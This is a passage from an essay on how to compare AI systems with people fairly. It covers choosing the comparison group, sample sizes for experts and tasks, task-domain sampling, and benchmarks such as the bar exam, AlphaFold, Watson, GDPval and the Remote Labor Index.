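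Published estimates put this last figure at either 45 or 48. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in c, since changing the failure rate from 31% to 27% would raise the figure from 45 to 48.

The same formula explains why the essay result drops so far. GPT-4 beat about 42% of first-timers on the essays, but about 32% of first-timers scored below 135, half the pass mark. Excluding that 32%, GPT-4 beat (0.42 − 0.32) / (1 − 0.32), or about 15%, of the rest. This group differs slightly from actual new lawyers, because a candidate with weak essays can still pass with a strong multiple-choice score.

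The essay marks are also less reliable than the rest. The trained lawyers who graded GPT-4's essays didn't report using the examiners' scoring guide or receiving official graders' training. If their marks were nine points too high, GPT-4's essays would fall from the 42nd percentile of first-time test-takers to the 24th.

The 90th percentile could be correct for February candidates, but hardly anyone who repeated the figure meant that group. For a claim about lawyers, the closest group in the table is the candidates who passed, but they are an imperfect match. They had just spent weeks revising, so experienced lawyers might do worse on the same exam. They also had little reason to aim far above the pass mark, so their scores may understate what they could have achieved. The claim that GPT-4 passed doesn't depend on the comparison group, because GPT-4 scored 28 points above the usual pass mark.

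### DALL-E 2 and the meaning of "skilled"

The bar exam percentile changed because someone used a chart for the wrong group. The rule in the Levels of AGI framework is to compare systems above the Emerging level only with adults who have the relevant skill, but one of its examples uses a different group. Morris and colleagues rate DALL-E 2, OpenAI's 2022 image generator, as Expert because its pictures are better than "most people are able to draw". Most people have little skill at drawing, and "most" could mean 51%, while Expert requires the 90th percentile.

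The choice of comparison group could change a system's rating by more than one level. DALL-E 2 could rank as Expert against all adults but below Competent against people who draw well, much as a coding system might beat 95% of all adults but only half of programmers.

One can defend the rating by setting a lower bar for "skilled". For English writing, the framework's comparison group is everyone who is literate and fluent, which is far wider than professional writers. If the equivalent for drawing is anyone who can sketch a recognisable dog, nearly all adults qualify, and the rule and the example no longer conflict. But Morris and colleagues don't set a bar for drawing, so a reader can't tell whether DALL-E 2 outperformed 90% of people who can draw a little or 90% of illustrators.

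Morris and colleagues think DALL-E 2 may be only Competent in practice, because most users can't write the prompts that produce its best pictures. So the rating also depends on who operates the system.

An evaluator can avoid the problem by setting a rule for who counts as skilled before testing anyone, such as "has been paid for an illustration in the past year". The rule should not depend on scores from the test itself, because the evaluator could then raise or lower the system's percentile by moving the cut-off.

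The bar exam formula also converts percentiles among all adults to percentiles among skilled adults, with c as the share of adults who lack the skill. If one adult in ten has a skill, the 99th percentile of all adults is only the 90th percentile of skilled adults, since (0.99 − 0.90) / 0.10 = 0.90. To reach the 99th percentile of skilled adults, the Exceptional level, a system would have to beat 99.9% of all adults. The conversion assumes that the system beats everyone without the skill, which is reasonable for programming but less safe for something like giving advice.

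### AlphaFold and tasks that people don't do

The comparison group for AlphaFold's rating is nearly empty, because top scientists don't normally predict a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence by reasoning alone. They measure the structure in a laboratory, for example by X-ray crystallography, or they run software. Morris and colleagues rate AlphaFold Superhuman, the level defined as outperforming 100% of humans, on the grounds that it predicts structures "above the level of the world's top scientists".

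What "100%" means depends on whom the evaluator counts:

- If the group is people who can do the task unaided, it has almost no members, and a percentage of nobody has no value.
- If the group is all humans, nearly everyone ties at the bottom. Any program that did better than guessing would also beat practically all of them, so a crude early prediction program could get the same label as AlphaFold.
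- If the group is scientists with laboratories, AlphaFold can't come out ahead on accuracy, because researchers judge its predictions by how closely they match structures measured in laboratories. It wins on speed and cost instead.

Morris and colleagues accept that a system with abilities unlike any human skill would outperform all humans by definition, and they suggest communicating with animals as a possible example. By the same reasoning, a supermarket barcode scanner outperforms 100% of humans at reading barcodes, which is true but doesn't help anyone judge how good the scanner is.

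Chess, by contrast, has millions of players, and their results against one another rank them from beginners to the world champion. Stockfish beats all of them, so its "100%" means that it has passed every point on a long and well-populated scale.

AlphaFold is an important achievement, but a human percentile is a poor measure of it. A criterion-referenced score, such as how far its predicted atom positions are from the measured ones, is more useful. An evaluator could also compare AlphaFold with the method it replaces and report how much time and money it saves.

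### How many people a percentile needs

Even with the right population, an evaluator can usually test only a small sample of it. If a system beats all 20 experts in a random sample, the sample is still too small to show that it outperforms 100% of experts.

Let P be the share of all experts whom the system would beat. A randomly chosen expert then has a probability P of scoring below it, and the chance that all n experts in a sample do so is Pⁿ. If P were 0.80, the system would beat all 20 with a probability of 0.80²⁰, or about 1%, so a clean sweep is strong evidence that P is higher than that. The usual standard is 95% confidence, which rules out any P that would produce a clean sweep less than 5% of the time. The lowest value that remains is:

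P = 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 experts, this is 0.86, so a perfect record against them supports a claim to about the 86th percentile, which is below the Expert level. The system could be much better than that, but 20 experts are too few to show it.

Turning the formula round gives the number of people needed, n = ln(0.05) / ln(P), rounded up. PNNL's *Nonparametric (Distribution-Free) Tolerance Limits*, from an American government laboratory, uses it to decide how many measurements are needed to declare a building clean after contamination. Applied to the Levels of AGI, it gives:

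| Claim | Skilled adults needed, if the system beats them all |
|---|---|
| Above the 50th percentile (Competent) | 5 |
| Above the 90th (Expert) | 29 |
| Above the 99th (Exceptional) | 299 |
| Above the 99.9th | 2,995 |
| Above 100% (Superhuman) | Everyone |

These numbers are minimums because they assume the system never loses. Beating 19 of 20 experts supports a claim to only the 78th percentile, and an Exceptional claim with one defeat needs 473 people. Sampling can't establish the Superhuman claim in the last row, so it needs some other argument, such as a contest that reliably identifies the best person in the world. Burnell and colleagues note that even a highly representative sample probably won't capture the full range of human ability. They would examine a system further before drawing conclusions from 99th-percentile scores.

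Real samples are often far smaller than these numbers. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a test of language models' cognitive abilities, has three human groups of 12: high-school students, PhD students and IT engineers with at least a bachelor's degree. Beating all 12 engineers would support a claim to only the 78th percentile of engineers. Beating all 36 people would raise the formula's answer to the 92nd percentile, but of a population made up equally of students aged about 17, PhD students and engineers, which no one would choose as a reference. Mid-range results are imprecise too. A model that beat six of the 12 engineers could plausibly be anywhere from about the 20th to the 80th percentile.

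Some evaluators use fewer but more qualified people. *TasteVal* (2026), which measures how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, recruited 24 people with directly relevant research experience, including some who had recently worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and NVIDIA. Each was paid to study the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting the tasks. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same computing budget and time limit, and the best attempt became the human baseline.

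*TasteVal*'s baseline is demanding in some ways, since the experts were well chosen and well prepared, but it can't support a claim to a high percentile. If only two experts try a task, the better of them will on average be at about the 67th percentile of such experts, and we can be 95% confident only that a system that beats both is above the 22nd percentile. The baseline is better suited to a claim such as "it did better than the best of the experts we hired".

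#### When a normal curve helps

An evaluator can get more from a small sample by assuming that scores follow a normal curve and using the sample's average and standard deviation. The National Research Council's *Testing of Body Armor Materials* (2012) explains the trade-off for a manufacturer that can't shoot at every vest. The normal method needs a smaller sample than methods that make no assumption about the curve, but it depends on the assumption being right.

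The normal method also needs a safety margin, because a small sample gives only a rough average and standard deviation. With 20 experts, a system has to score about 3.3 sample standard deviations above the sample average to support a 99th-percentile claim at 95% confidence. The textbook value of 2.33 would be enough only if the evaluator knew the true average and standard deviation. The assumption that scores are normally distributed is also weakest for the very best people, where a 99th-percentile claim depends on it most. Many tests have a maximum score, and a few experts may be far better than the rest.

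This arithmetic holds only if the experts are sampled at random. Twenty colleagues from one laboratory, or the first twenty volunteers, may be systematically better or worse than experts in general, and adding more people from the same source won't correct the bias.

### What existing human baselines leave out

An evaluator who can't afford to test people will usually take a human score from a benchmark's published report. Wei, Paskov and colleagues argued in a 2025 paper that human baselines in AI evaluation need more rigour and transparency. The problems they documented include small samples, participants chosen because they were easy to recruit, different questions for people and models, and unreported uncertainty, according to *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026).

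A more recent audit, *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), checked 101 reports that introduced benchmarks on answering questions about images. Fifty-two had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of people behind it, so a reader could do the sample-size arithmetic above for at most 21. Kang and colleagues stress that poor documentation doesn't prove the human studies were poor, but a reader can't tell which, if any, were careful.

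To calculate a model's percentile, an evaluator needs to know how widely people's scores spread, even when the average is well documented. If people average 80% on a benchmark and a model scores 85%, the model is at about the 84th percentile when the standard deviation is 5 points, but only about the 60th when it is 20. Many reports on new models compare them with a single human figure. In those reports, "above the human baseline" means only that the model beat the average of some group.

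The human average can be hard to reproduce because it depends on how people are tested. Kang and colleagues gave 153 people and 20 models the same 960 questions from ten of these benchmarks. People got 67% right when they saw each picture for 80 milliseconds and then read the question, and 13 of the models scored higher. They got 81% right when they read the question first and could look at the picture for as long as they liked, and only six models scored higher than that.

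The gap from published scores was sometimes larger. On V*, a benchmark about small details in large pictures, the published human accuracy is about 99%, but the best result in the new study was 61%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Kang and colleagues used a sample of 96 questions and reduced each to two options. But having fewer options should have made the questions easier, so the format probably doesn't explain the drop. The researchers suggest that people may have been unable to make out the details on a fixed-size screen. If so, 61% is a poor estimate of what people can see when they can zoom in, and the older figure may be more accurate.

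Reporting standards are starting to address these gaps. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, asks developers to state how many people took part, what their qualifications were, how they were recruited and what resources they had. A developer with no human baseline has to explain why. The psychologists' *Standards* also ask for participation rates, which matter for experts because if 200 are invited and 15 accept, those 15 may be the ones who expected to do well.

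### Ranking AI against the whole world

Romero and colleagues propose replacing these different comparison groups with the same population for every benchmark, everyone alive, without testing people again for each one. They build on the ADeLe scales from *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), which rate, from 0 upwards, how much a question demands of abilities such as logical reasoning or attention. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it has a 50% chance of success, provided the question's other demands are lower.

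The original scales have a rough human meaning. Each step up is supposed to make a question ten times rarer in terms of who can answer it, so that 10% of the world's people could answer a question at level 1, 1% at level 2 and 0.1% at level 3. Nobody had checked this against data on people, and Romero and colleagues set out to do so in four steps:

1. They collected text-only questions with known human success rates from five sources, including the international school tests PISA and TIMSS, an open set of reasoning tests called ICAR, and the UK Biobank health study.
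2. A language model rated each question's demands on 18 scales.
3. Language models estimated what share of the world's population would answer each question correctly. For example, 19% of the 15-year-olds in PISA could work out a man's walking speed from a formula about his footprints. The model received that figure, a description of the students and the question, and had to allow for such things as age, schooling, forgetting and illness.
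4. Romero and colleagues compared these estimates with the rated demands, to find how much rarer success becomes with each step on each scale.

The steps were very uneven. Each step up made success about 32 times rarer on the scale for volume, which reflects how long a task takes, but only 1.6 times rarer on the scale for comprehension and expression. Two steps up cut the share of people who succeed by a factor of about 1,000 on the first scale and less than 3 on the second, so "level 3" on both would describe very different human achievements. After correcting for this, Romero and colleagues found that, relative to people, current AI is further ahead in knowledge than in other abilities.

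The exact factors are uncertain because each comes from a straight line fitted to at most five averages, and some of the lines fit badly. On the scale for understanding other minds, questions rated more demanding came out easier, probably because there were few hard questions.

#### How well the estimates hold up

No one has tested a random sample of humanity on these questions, so the world estimates can't be checked directly. Romero and colleagues instead gave the models the results of one subgroup, such as women or the students of one country, and asked them to predict the result for everyone in the same dataset. A fair baseline is to make no adjustment and assume that everyone does as well as the subgroup.

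| | Average error, language models | Average error, no adjustment | Correlation, language models | Correlation, no adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAR | 3 to 4 points | 7 points | 0.92 to 0.98 | 0.95 |
| TIMSS | 12 to 16 points | 13 points | 0.53 to 0.71 | 0.83 |

On ICAR, the models roughly halved the error. On TIMSS, where the questions are more varied and results differ more between countries, they did no better overall than making no adjustment, and they were worse at ordering the questions by difficulty. The ICAR result was also easier to get, because about three-quarters of the people in its main sample lived in the United States.

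The TIMSS failures were uneven across countries. In one cluster, which included the United States, England and Australia, the correlation was about 0.59. In another, which included Singapore, Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia, it was 0.02, so the predictions contained almost no information about which questions people found hard. Romero and colleagues take this as evidence that the method gets predictably worse with cultural distance, and suggest that the models are wrong about what schools in those countries teach. They may be right, but the pattern is a serious weakness in a scale meant to represent the world, because most people live outside the countries where the method works best.

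The validation also tests a smaller extrapolation than the method requires. It uses one country's results to predict those of all TIMSS students, who are all schoolchildren. Extrapolating from TIMSS to the world means estimating the scores of farmers in their sixties and adults who never went to school, and none of the five sources was designed to sample these groups.

#### Everyone alive as a reference population

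Romero and colleagues acknowledge that ranking AI against the whole world's population makes "human level" easier to reach, because that population includes babies and people with age-related cognitive decline. About a quarter of the world's people are under 15. If none of them can do a task, a system that only matched the median person aged 15 or over would be at about the 62nd percentile of humanity (25 plus half of 75).

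They reply that the population only fixes the unit, much as people could define a unit of length by the average human foot and then use it to measure anything. An evaluator can then place any group on the scale, such as nurses or 15-year-old students, and compare a system with that group. This is a good answer for the scale itself, and it would let evaluators compare results from benchmarks that never had human baselines. It doesn't help with the phrase "human level", which most readers will take to mean a capable adult. An evaluator who used the scale for a rating would still have to name a comparison group and would need real scores from that group to place it on the scale.

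## Sampling the tasks

A percentile can still mislead when the system is compared with the right people, if the test uses the wrong tasks. The task domain is the full set of tasks a rating is meant to cover, and a test contains only a sample of them. If an evaluator says that a system does tax work better than 90% of tax advisers, the domain is everything tax advisers do, which is far more than any test could include. The evaluator therefore has to choose the tasks as carefully as the comparison group.

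### How to draw the sample

For the tax system, the work has five steps:

1. Define the domain precisely enough to settle doubtful cases. "Work that advisers in small firms did for clients last year" tells the evaluator whether court appearances count. "Tax" doesn't.
2. List its parts. Suppose time sheets show that advisers spend 50% of their hours on tax returns, 25% on clients' questions, 15% on letters to the tax authority and 10% on finding mistakes in clients' records.
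3. Draw tasks at random from each part, for example by picking old case files by number. If one task in ten involves finding mistakes, a random draw of 20 tasks from the whole domain would include none of them 12% of the time. Drawing from each part separately prevents this.
4. Set the weights before seeing any results. If the system scores 95%, 80%, 70% and 20% on the four parts, its total is 80% when weighted by hours and 66% when the parts count equally. Both weightings are defensible, but an evaluator who chooses between them afterwards is choosing the result.
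5. Keep some tasks private, and replace them as they leak. A system that has already seen the solutions may do well without having the skill.

Burnell and colleagues also want an independent third party to audit the tasks. They recommend testing each ability in several formats, such as multiple-choice and open questions, because the quirks of a single format can raise or lower scores for both people and machines.

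Morris and colleagues accept that nobody can list everything a sufficiently general intelligence could do, so they propose rating general ability with a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. They write that to show a system has not reached a given level, a tester only has to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. This is hard to reconcile with their view that a system could reach a level without passing every task. A tester who finds a failure still has to argue that it is common or important enough to matter.

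### Why uneven test-takers need longer tests

In domain sampling theory, which psychologists developed in the mid-twentieth century, a test score is an estimate of the score a person would get on the whole domain. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues worked out in the 1960s and early 1970s, divides the error in that estimate among its sources, such as the choice of tasks, the graders and the day of the test. For tasks, it treats a score as a sum:

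score = overall average + test-taker's general level + easiness of the task + interaction

The interaction is how much better or worse this test-taker does on this task than their general level and the task's difficulty would predict. (In practice, it also includes random noise.) Here are two workers and an AI system on three tasks, with made-up scores out of 100:

| | Invoice | Letter | Floor plan | Average |
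|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker A | 80 | 70 | 60 | 70 |
| Worker B | 70 | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| AI system | 100 | 95 | 0 | 65 |

Worker A beats Worker B by 10 points on every task, so a test of any single task would rank them correctly. The AI system's average is midway between theirs. An evenly skilled worker with that average would score 75, 65 and 55, while the system scores 25 points higher on the first task, 30 higher on the second and 55 lower on the third. A test of only the invoice and the letter would rank the system above both workers, and a test of only the floor plan would rank it last.

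If everyone does the same tasks, an unusually hard set lowers everyone's score, so difficulty largely cancels out of the comparison. The interaction remains, and only more tasks can reduce its effect on the average. If its standard deviation is s, the typical error in an average over n random tasks is s / √n. Suppose s is 10 points for people and 40 for a machine. With 16 tasks, the typical error is 2.5 points for a person and 10 for the machine. The machine would need 256 tasks to bring its error down to 2.5. If people's scores on the whole domain have a standard deviation of 10 points, a 10-point error can lift a machine from the 50th percentile to the 84th.

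People can perform unevenly too, especially on long practical tasks. In a 1993 study of hands-on school assessments, Richard Shavelson and colleagues found that the choice of tasks caused more error than disagreement between graders did. But a test's published reliability applies to the people who took it, and an evaluator shouldn't assume the test is equally reliable for a machine whose skills are much more uneven.

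A model release in September 2026 shows this interaction. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, using Elo ratings, which are calculated from head-to-head comparisons. Astra scored about 90 points higher than Sol on multi-week office projects but about 45 points lower on a set of shorter work tasks from 44 occupations. Under the usual Elo formula, a 45-point deficit means judges would prefer Sol's work about 56% of the time. Astra took about half as many steps per task as Sol on the shorter tasks, so its lower score may reflect less work per task rather than less skill. Either way, an evaluator who used one test to predict performance on the other kind of work would have got the direction of change wrong.

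### How many tasks it takes to find a weakness

Suppose a system fails 5% of the tasks in a domain. The chance that it passes all ten tasks in a random sample is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If it fails 30% of the domain, the chance is 0.70¹⁰, or about 3%. A sample of ten tasks will therefore usually reveal a large weakness but miss a small one.

| Share of the domain the system fails | Chance that 10 tasks miss it | Chance that 50 tasks miss it | Tasks needed for a 95% chance of at least one failure |
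|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 299 |
| 5% | 60% | 8% | 59 |
| 10% | 35% | 0.5% | 29 |
| 30% | 3% | almost 0 | 9 |

The last column uses the same formula as the number of experts a system must beat, with tasks in place of people. An evaluator has to decide in advance the lowest failure rate worth detecting. A 5% failure rate may not matter for a system that suggests film titles, but for one that files tax returns, it could mean a penalty for one client in twenty.

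### When a bigger sample doesn't help

This arithmetic assumes that every task in the domain had a chance of being selected. Evaluators often choose tasks because a machine can attempt them or because a computer can mark the answers. The excluded tasks then have no chance of appearing, however many questions the test has.

Suppose a computer can mark 40% of the tasks in a domain. A system passes 90% of those but only 20% of the others, so its score on the whole domain is 0.40 × 90 + 0.60 × 20, or 48%. A test made only of tasks that a computer can mark will give about 90%. Increasing the test from 100 tasks to 10,000 reduces the typical random error from 3 points to 0.3, but the test still overestimates the system's score on the whole domain by about 42 points.

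An evaluator who can't test the excluded tasks can at least report how much they could change the score. The system's domain score would be 36% if it failed all of them and 96% if it passed them all, a range too wide to support a rating. Morris and colleagues warn against relying on easily automated measures, which may not capture the skills people value. They would include open-ended and interactive tasks, even though these are harder to grade.

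### Watson at *Jeopardy!* and in cancer care

In February 2011, IBM's Watson beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the most successful players of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, in a match on the show. Yet Morris and colleagues list Watson as only Competent, the 50th-percentile level. Their table doesn't name a task for Watson, so a reader can't tell what the rating refers to.

If the domain is *Jeopardy!* clues, a rating of Competent looks far too low for Watson. It beat Jennings and Rutter, whom the producers chose for their records, and that is stronger evidence than a win over two randomly chosen players would be. Even allowing for Watson's speed on the buzzer, the match is good evidence for a rating of Exceptional.

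But *Jeopardy!* clues are an unusual sample of questions. They nearly always have a short, known answer, and IBM's researchers found that about 95% of the answers in one sample were titles of Wikipedia articles. IBM and the producers also left out clues that used pictures or sound. If the domain is all the questions people ask, it includes requests for explanations, questions that need a follow-up and questions with no agreed answer, and Watson's win isn't evidence about those. A rating of Competent may be a fair guess for this wider domain, but nobody has published the human comparison that would settle it.

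IBM then used the Watson name for medical products. Watson for Oncology, which IBM developed with the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, took in a patient's details and ranked possible treatments. It was a separate product from the quiz program and was trained differently, so its results can't change the *Jeopardy!* rating. But they show how little a buyer could have learned from the quiz about how well a Watson product would rank cancer treatments.

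Watson for Oncology's results also depended on which cases researchers sampled. Doctors at a hospital in Bengaluru, India, compared its advice with their own panel's decisions on 638 breast cancers and found 93% agreement. A study of 362 patients in China found 96% agreement for ovarian cancer but only 12% for stomach cancer. At those rates, a sample with nine ovarian cases for every stomach case would give 88% agreement overall, and one with nine stomach cases for every ovarian case would give 20%.

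The 12% figure measures agreement with local doctors, so it doesn't mean that 88% of the advice was bad. The Chinese researchers thought the figure might be low because the two countries differ in which drugs are available and how common the disease is. More worryingly, the health news site STAT reported in 2018 that IBM's internal documents described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. According to STAT, the developers had trained the product on a small number of invented cases instead of real patients' records. Invented cases tend to leave out complications that their writers didn't anticipate.

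### AlphaGeometry and the other three fields

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a contest for school students with six problems drawn from algebra, combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement), geometry and number theory. In January 2024, Google DeepMind announced AlphaGeometry, which solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from past contests. The average gold medallist would have solved 25.9. In February 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaGeometry 2 had solved 42 of 50, against 40.9 for the average gold medallist.

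Even within geometry, the earlier test left out problems that couldn't be expressed in the formal language AlphaGeometry reads. The test for AlphaGeometry 2 covered all the contest's geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, and a problem counted as a failure if the system couldn't read it. The original AlphaGeometry solved 54% of this wider set, compared with 83% of its own test. The wider set also included a few newer problems, but most of the drop probably came from problems the original system couldn't read. AlphaGeometry 2 could read 88% of the wider set.

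The comparison between AlphaGeometry 2 and gold medallists is therefore justified for geometry, but calling its performance "gold-medal mathematics" would extend the claim to four fields on evidence from one. Each IMO problem is worth 7 points, and most contests have one or two geometry problems. The 2024 contest had one, so a system that could do only geometry would have scored at most 7 out of 42. Even two perfect geometry solutions would give 14 points, too few for a bronze medal, which took 16 points in 2024 and 19 in 2025.

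At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind combined AlphaGeometry 2 with AlphaProof, a system for problems outside geometry. Together they scored 28, one point short of gold, and failed two problems, both in combinatorics. A year later, general language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems and scored 35, enough for gold. The one they missed was also in combinatorics.

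General models have since moved well beyond school contests. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 35.4% in April 2026 on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the same set that September. The criticism that AlphaGeometry 2 covers only one field was fair, but it isn't a reason to doubt what today's general models can do in the other three fields.

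### Two samples of paid work

Two large test sets compare AI with working professionals, and they give very different results. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on tasks that professionals with an average of 14 years' experience had written based on the kind of work they do. The *Remote Labor Index* (RLI; Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), developed by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, used projects that freelancers had already completed for paying clients.

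| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, of which 220 are public | 240, of which 10 are public |
| Source | Tasks written by professionals | Real projects from the freelance site Upwork |
| Kind of work | 44 occupations, mostly research and writing | 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, with a lot of design, video, audio and 3D modelling |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours (median 11.5) |
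| Main score | Share of tasks on which experts rate the AI's work as good as the professional's or better | The same comparison, made as a reasonable client would make it |

GDPval follows much of the procedure for drawing a sample. According to Brand and Burnham's *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026), its developers started with the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP, picked 44 occupations with substantial digital work, and had experts write 30 tasks for each. This guarantees that every selected occupation appears. But the experts wrote the tasks instead of drawing them at random from past work. They also put all the necessary information in the prompt and its attached files, or left it for the AI to find online.

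The tasks in Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index* (RLI) are more realistic but were chosen less systematically. The developers collected 550 projects and screened them down to 240, excluding physical work, work that takes a long time to evaluate and anything that requires talking to the client. Brand and Burnham add that graders had to be able to judge the output by eye or ear, which is why multimedia work dominates. Freelancers received an average of $41 for an old work sample, and the pool of projects also depended on which samples they chose to hand over.

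#### The same models on both tests

Three OpenAI models have scores on both:

| Model | GDPval, wins or ties | RLI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.8% | 1.67% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.25% |

The RLI figures come from Scale AI's leaderboard. The GDPval figures for GPT-5 come from Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can Already Do Some Work Tasks*, those for GPT-5.2 from Brand and Burnham, and those for GPT-5.5 from OpenAI. The settings sometimes differed. For example, GPT-5.2 ran with more reasoning effort on GDPval than on RLI.

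Chance can't explain a gap this large. GPT-5.5's 6.25% is 15 projects out of 240, and if those projects were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 4% to 10%. (Scale AI says that it scores models on the 230 private projects, but its published rates match whole numbers of projects out of 240, so the public ones seem to count too.)

Both tests rank the three models in the same order, but they give different results for how the models compare with people, which is what a percentile measures. If the professional on each task is typical of the field, the share of tasks an AI wins is its average percentile rank among such professionals. GPT-5.2's 71% on GDPval consists of 50% wins and 21% ties, which puts it at the 50th percentile if ties don't count and at about the 60th if half of them do. By this rough estimate, GPT-5.2 just reaches the Competent threshold on GDPval's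 tasks but is no higher than about the 3rd percentile on RLI's.

Newer models have done much better on RLI. When RLI launched in October 2025, the best system scored 2.5%. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and its Fable 5 scored 15.8%, the highest on the leaderboard in July 2026. Part of the rise comes from better software around the models. Models released since July may well score higher.

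GDPval's newest scores no longer compare models with people, because Artificial Analysis runs the public tasks itself and compares models only with one another. Artificial Analysis (2026) put Fable 5 first in June with an Elo rating of 1932. By late November, on a revised scale, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* put Opus 5.5 first at 1866 and had Fable 5.2 at 1830. Fable 5.2's lower rating doesn't show that it is worse than Fable 5, because the scale changed between the two. The scale now fixes a DeepSeek model at 1600. On the usual Elo formula, judges would prefer Opus 5.5's work to that model's about 82% of the time, but this doesn't measure how either model compares with a professional.

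#### Why the two tests disagree

RLI's projects take people about four times as long, but that doesn't seem to explain the difference. The Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on the longer projects, and if anything their success rate rose slightly. Models still couldn't do some jobs that are quick for a person, such as transcribing music, but they finished some work in minutes that takes people hours.

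The type of output probably matters more. GDPval mostly asks for documents and spreadsheets, while RLI often asks for animations, floor plans and 3D objects. In one RLI project, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied a good-looking picture from an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. RLI's early successes included image generation and audio editing, but also report writing and data retrieval, which resemble GDPval's tasks. This fits the output explanation, though nobody has tested it by giving the same models and experts matched tasks of both kinds. The software available to the models also differed, so test conditions may account for some of the gap.

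The need to grade the work skewed the two samples in opposite directions. Self-contained documents are easy to compare, and models are good at producing them. Work that graders can judge at a glance in a web viewer tends to be visual, and models are weak at that. Evaluators can also lower scores on purpose. APEX-Agents, a test of investment banking, consulting and legal tasks, was revised repeatedly to make the tasks harder for AI. Opus 4.6 led it in February 2026 with 30%. Brand and Burnham think it is unclear how far those revisions made the tasks unrepresentative of real work. Tasks that AI fails are useful for tracking progress, but scores on them are no better a guide to a whole profession than scores on tasks that AI does easily.

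Cheaper grading would let evaluators draw larger and more varied samples. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for RLI and adjusted it until it agreed with the overall human pass rate for four earlier models, 3.3%. On models it had not seen, it was far too generous:

| Model | Human graders | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help track progress. It can't yet compare the models with humans, because a grader has to open the 3D file to discover that an attractive picture is a fake, and current AI systems are weak at using 3D software.

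Human graders are much more consistent. Scale AI reports 94.4% agreement among them, using a majority vote of three. In generalizability theory, this keeps the grading error small but does not reduce the task-sampling error, because agreement about how to grade an animation does not make animations more typical of remote work.

#### Which score to use

GDPval is the better benchmark for rating a system for office documents, and RLI is better for rating one for freelance multimedia work. Neither supports a claim about "remote work" or "the economy", and Brand and Burnham say that both measure less than their names suggest. Even a perfect score on either wouldn't show that AI could do a whole job, because both tests give a single clear request and leave out the conversations in which a worker learns what a client wants.

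RLI covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, or 36%. If every category counted equally and Fable 5 scored 15.8% across those 23, its rate for the whole site could be anywhere from about 6%, if it failed everything else, to about 70%, if it succeeded at everything else. The true figure is unlikely to be near either end. Narrowing the range would require tasks from the missing categories, rather than more from categories already covered, such as animation.

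### Checking what the tasks demand

A test can also fail to represent its domain in ways that a list of job categories doesn't show, because tasks in the same category can require different abilities. Evaluators can check for this with the ADeLe scales, which Romero and colleagues used to compare AI with the world's population. Zhou and colleagues, who developed the scales, used them to rate about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks. The scales cover the abilities and knowledge a question requires, and how hard it is to answer by guessing.

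The ratings produce a demand profile, which shows how much of each ability a test requires. A good reasoning test should have questions that depend mainly on reasoning, at levels from easy to very hard. Many of the benchmarks didn't meet this standard. One set of civil service exam questions, intended as a test of logical reasoning, also demanded specialised knowledge and metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking). TimeQA, a test of reasoning about time, contained only questions of medium difficulty, so it couldn't separate weak systems from very weak ones or strong systems from very strong ones.

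A small example shows how much this can distort a ranking. Suppose a "reasoning" test has 70 questions that need knowledge at level 4 and reasoning at level 2, and 30 that need knowledge at level 1 and reasoning at level 4. For simplicity, assume a system answers a question correctly whenever both of its abilities exceed the question's demands.

| | Knowledge | Reasoning | Score on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
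| System A | 5 | 3 | 70 |
| System B | 2 | 5 | 30 |

System B is the better reasoner but gets less than half of System A's score, so an evaluator who knew only the test's name would wrongly rank System A higher. With the demand profile, the evaluator could report the thirty reasoning questions separately, on which System B scores 100% and System A scores 0%.

To check a sample of tasks, the evaluator rates both the test and a random batch of real work from the domain, then compares the profiles. If tax advisers' case files often require working out what a confused client means, and the test questions never do, the evaluator needs to add questions that require it. This check is more useful than counting topics, since a test can cover every chapter of the tax code with questions that need only recall.

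A language model supplies the method's ratings, and some are doubtful, such as those for understanding other minds. Zhou and colleagues built the scales for text questions, so an evaluator would need to write new scales for producing animations and floor plans before profiling those tasks in RLI.

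## Setting the conditions: tools, attempts and time

Even a well-chosen set of tasks gives a misleading percentile if the system and the people it is compared with work under different conditions. A student with an open textbook will probably outscore classmates whose books are closed, so ranking them together would be unfair. AI evaluations often make this kind of comparison because it is easy to give a machine software tools and repeated attempts, while testing people with the same help takes more time and money.

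### The model, the system or the person using it

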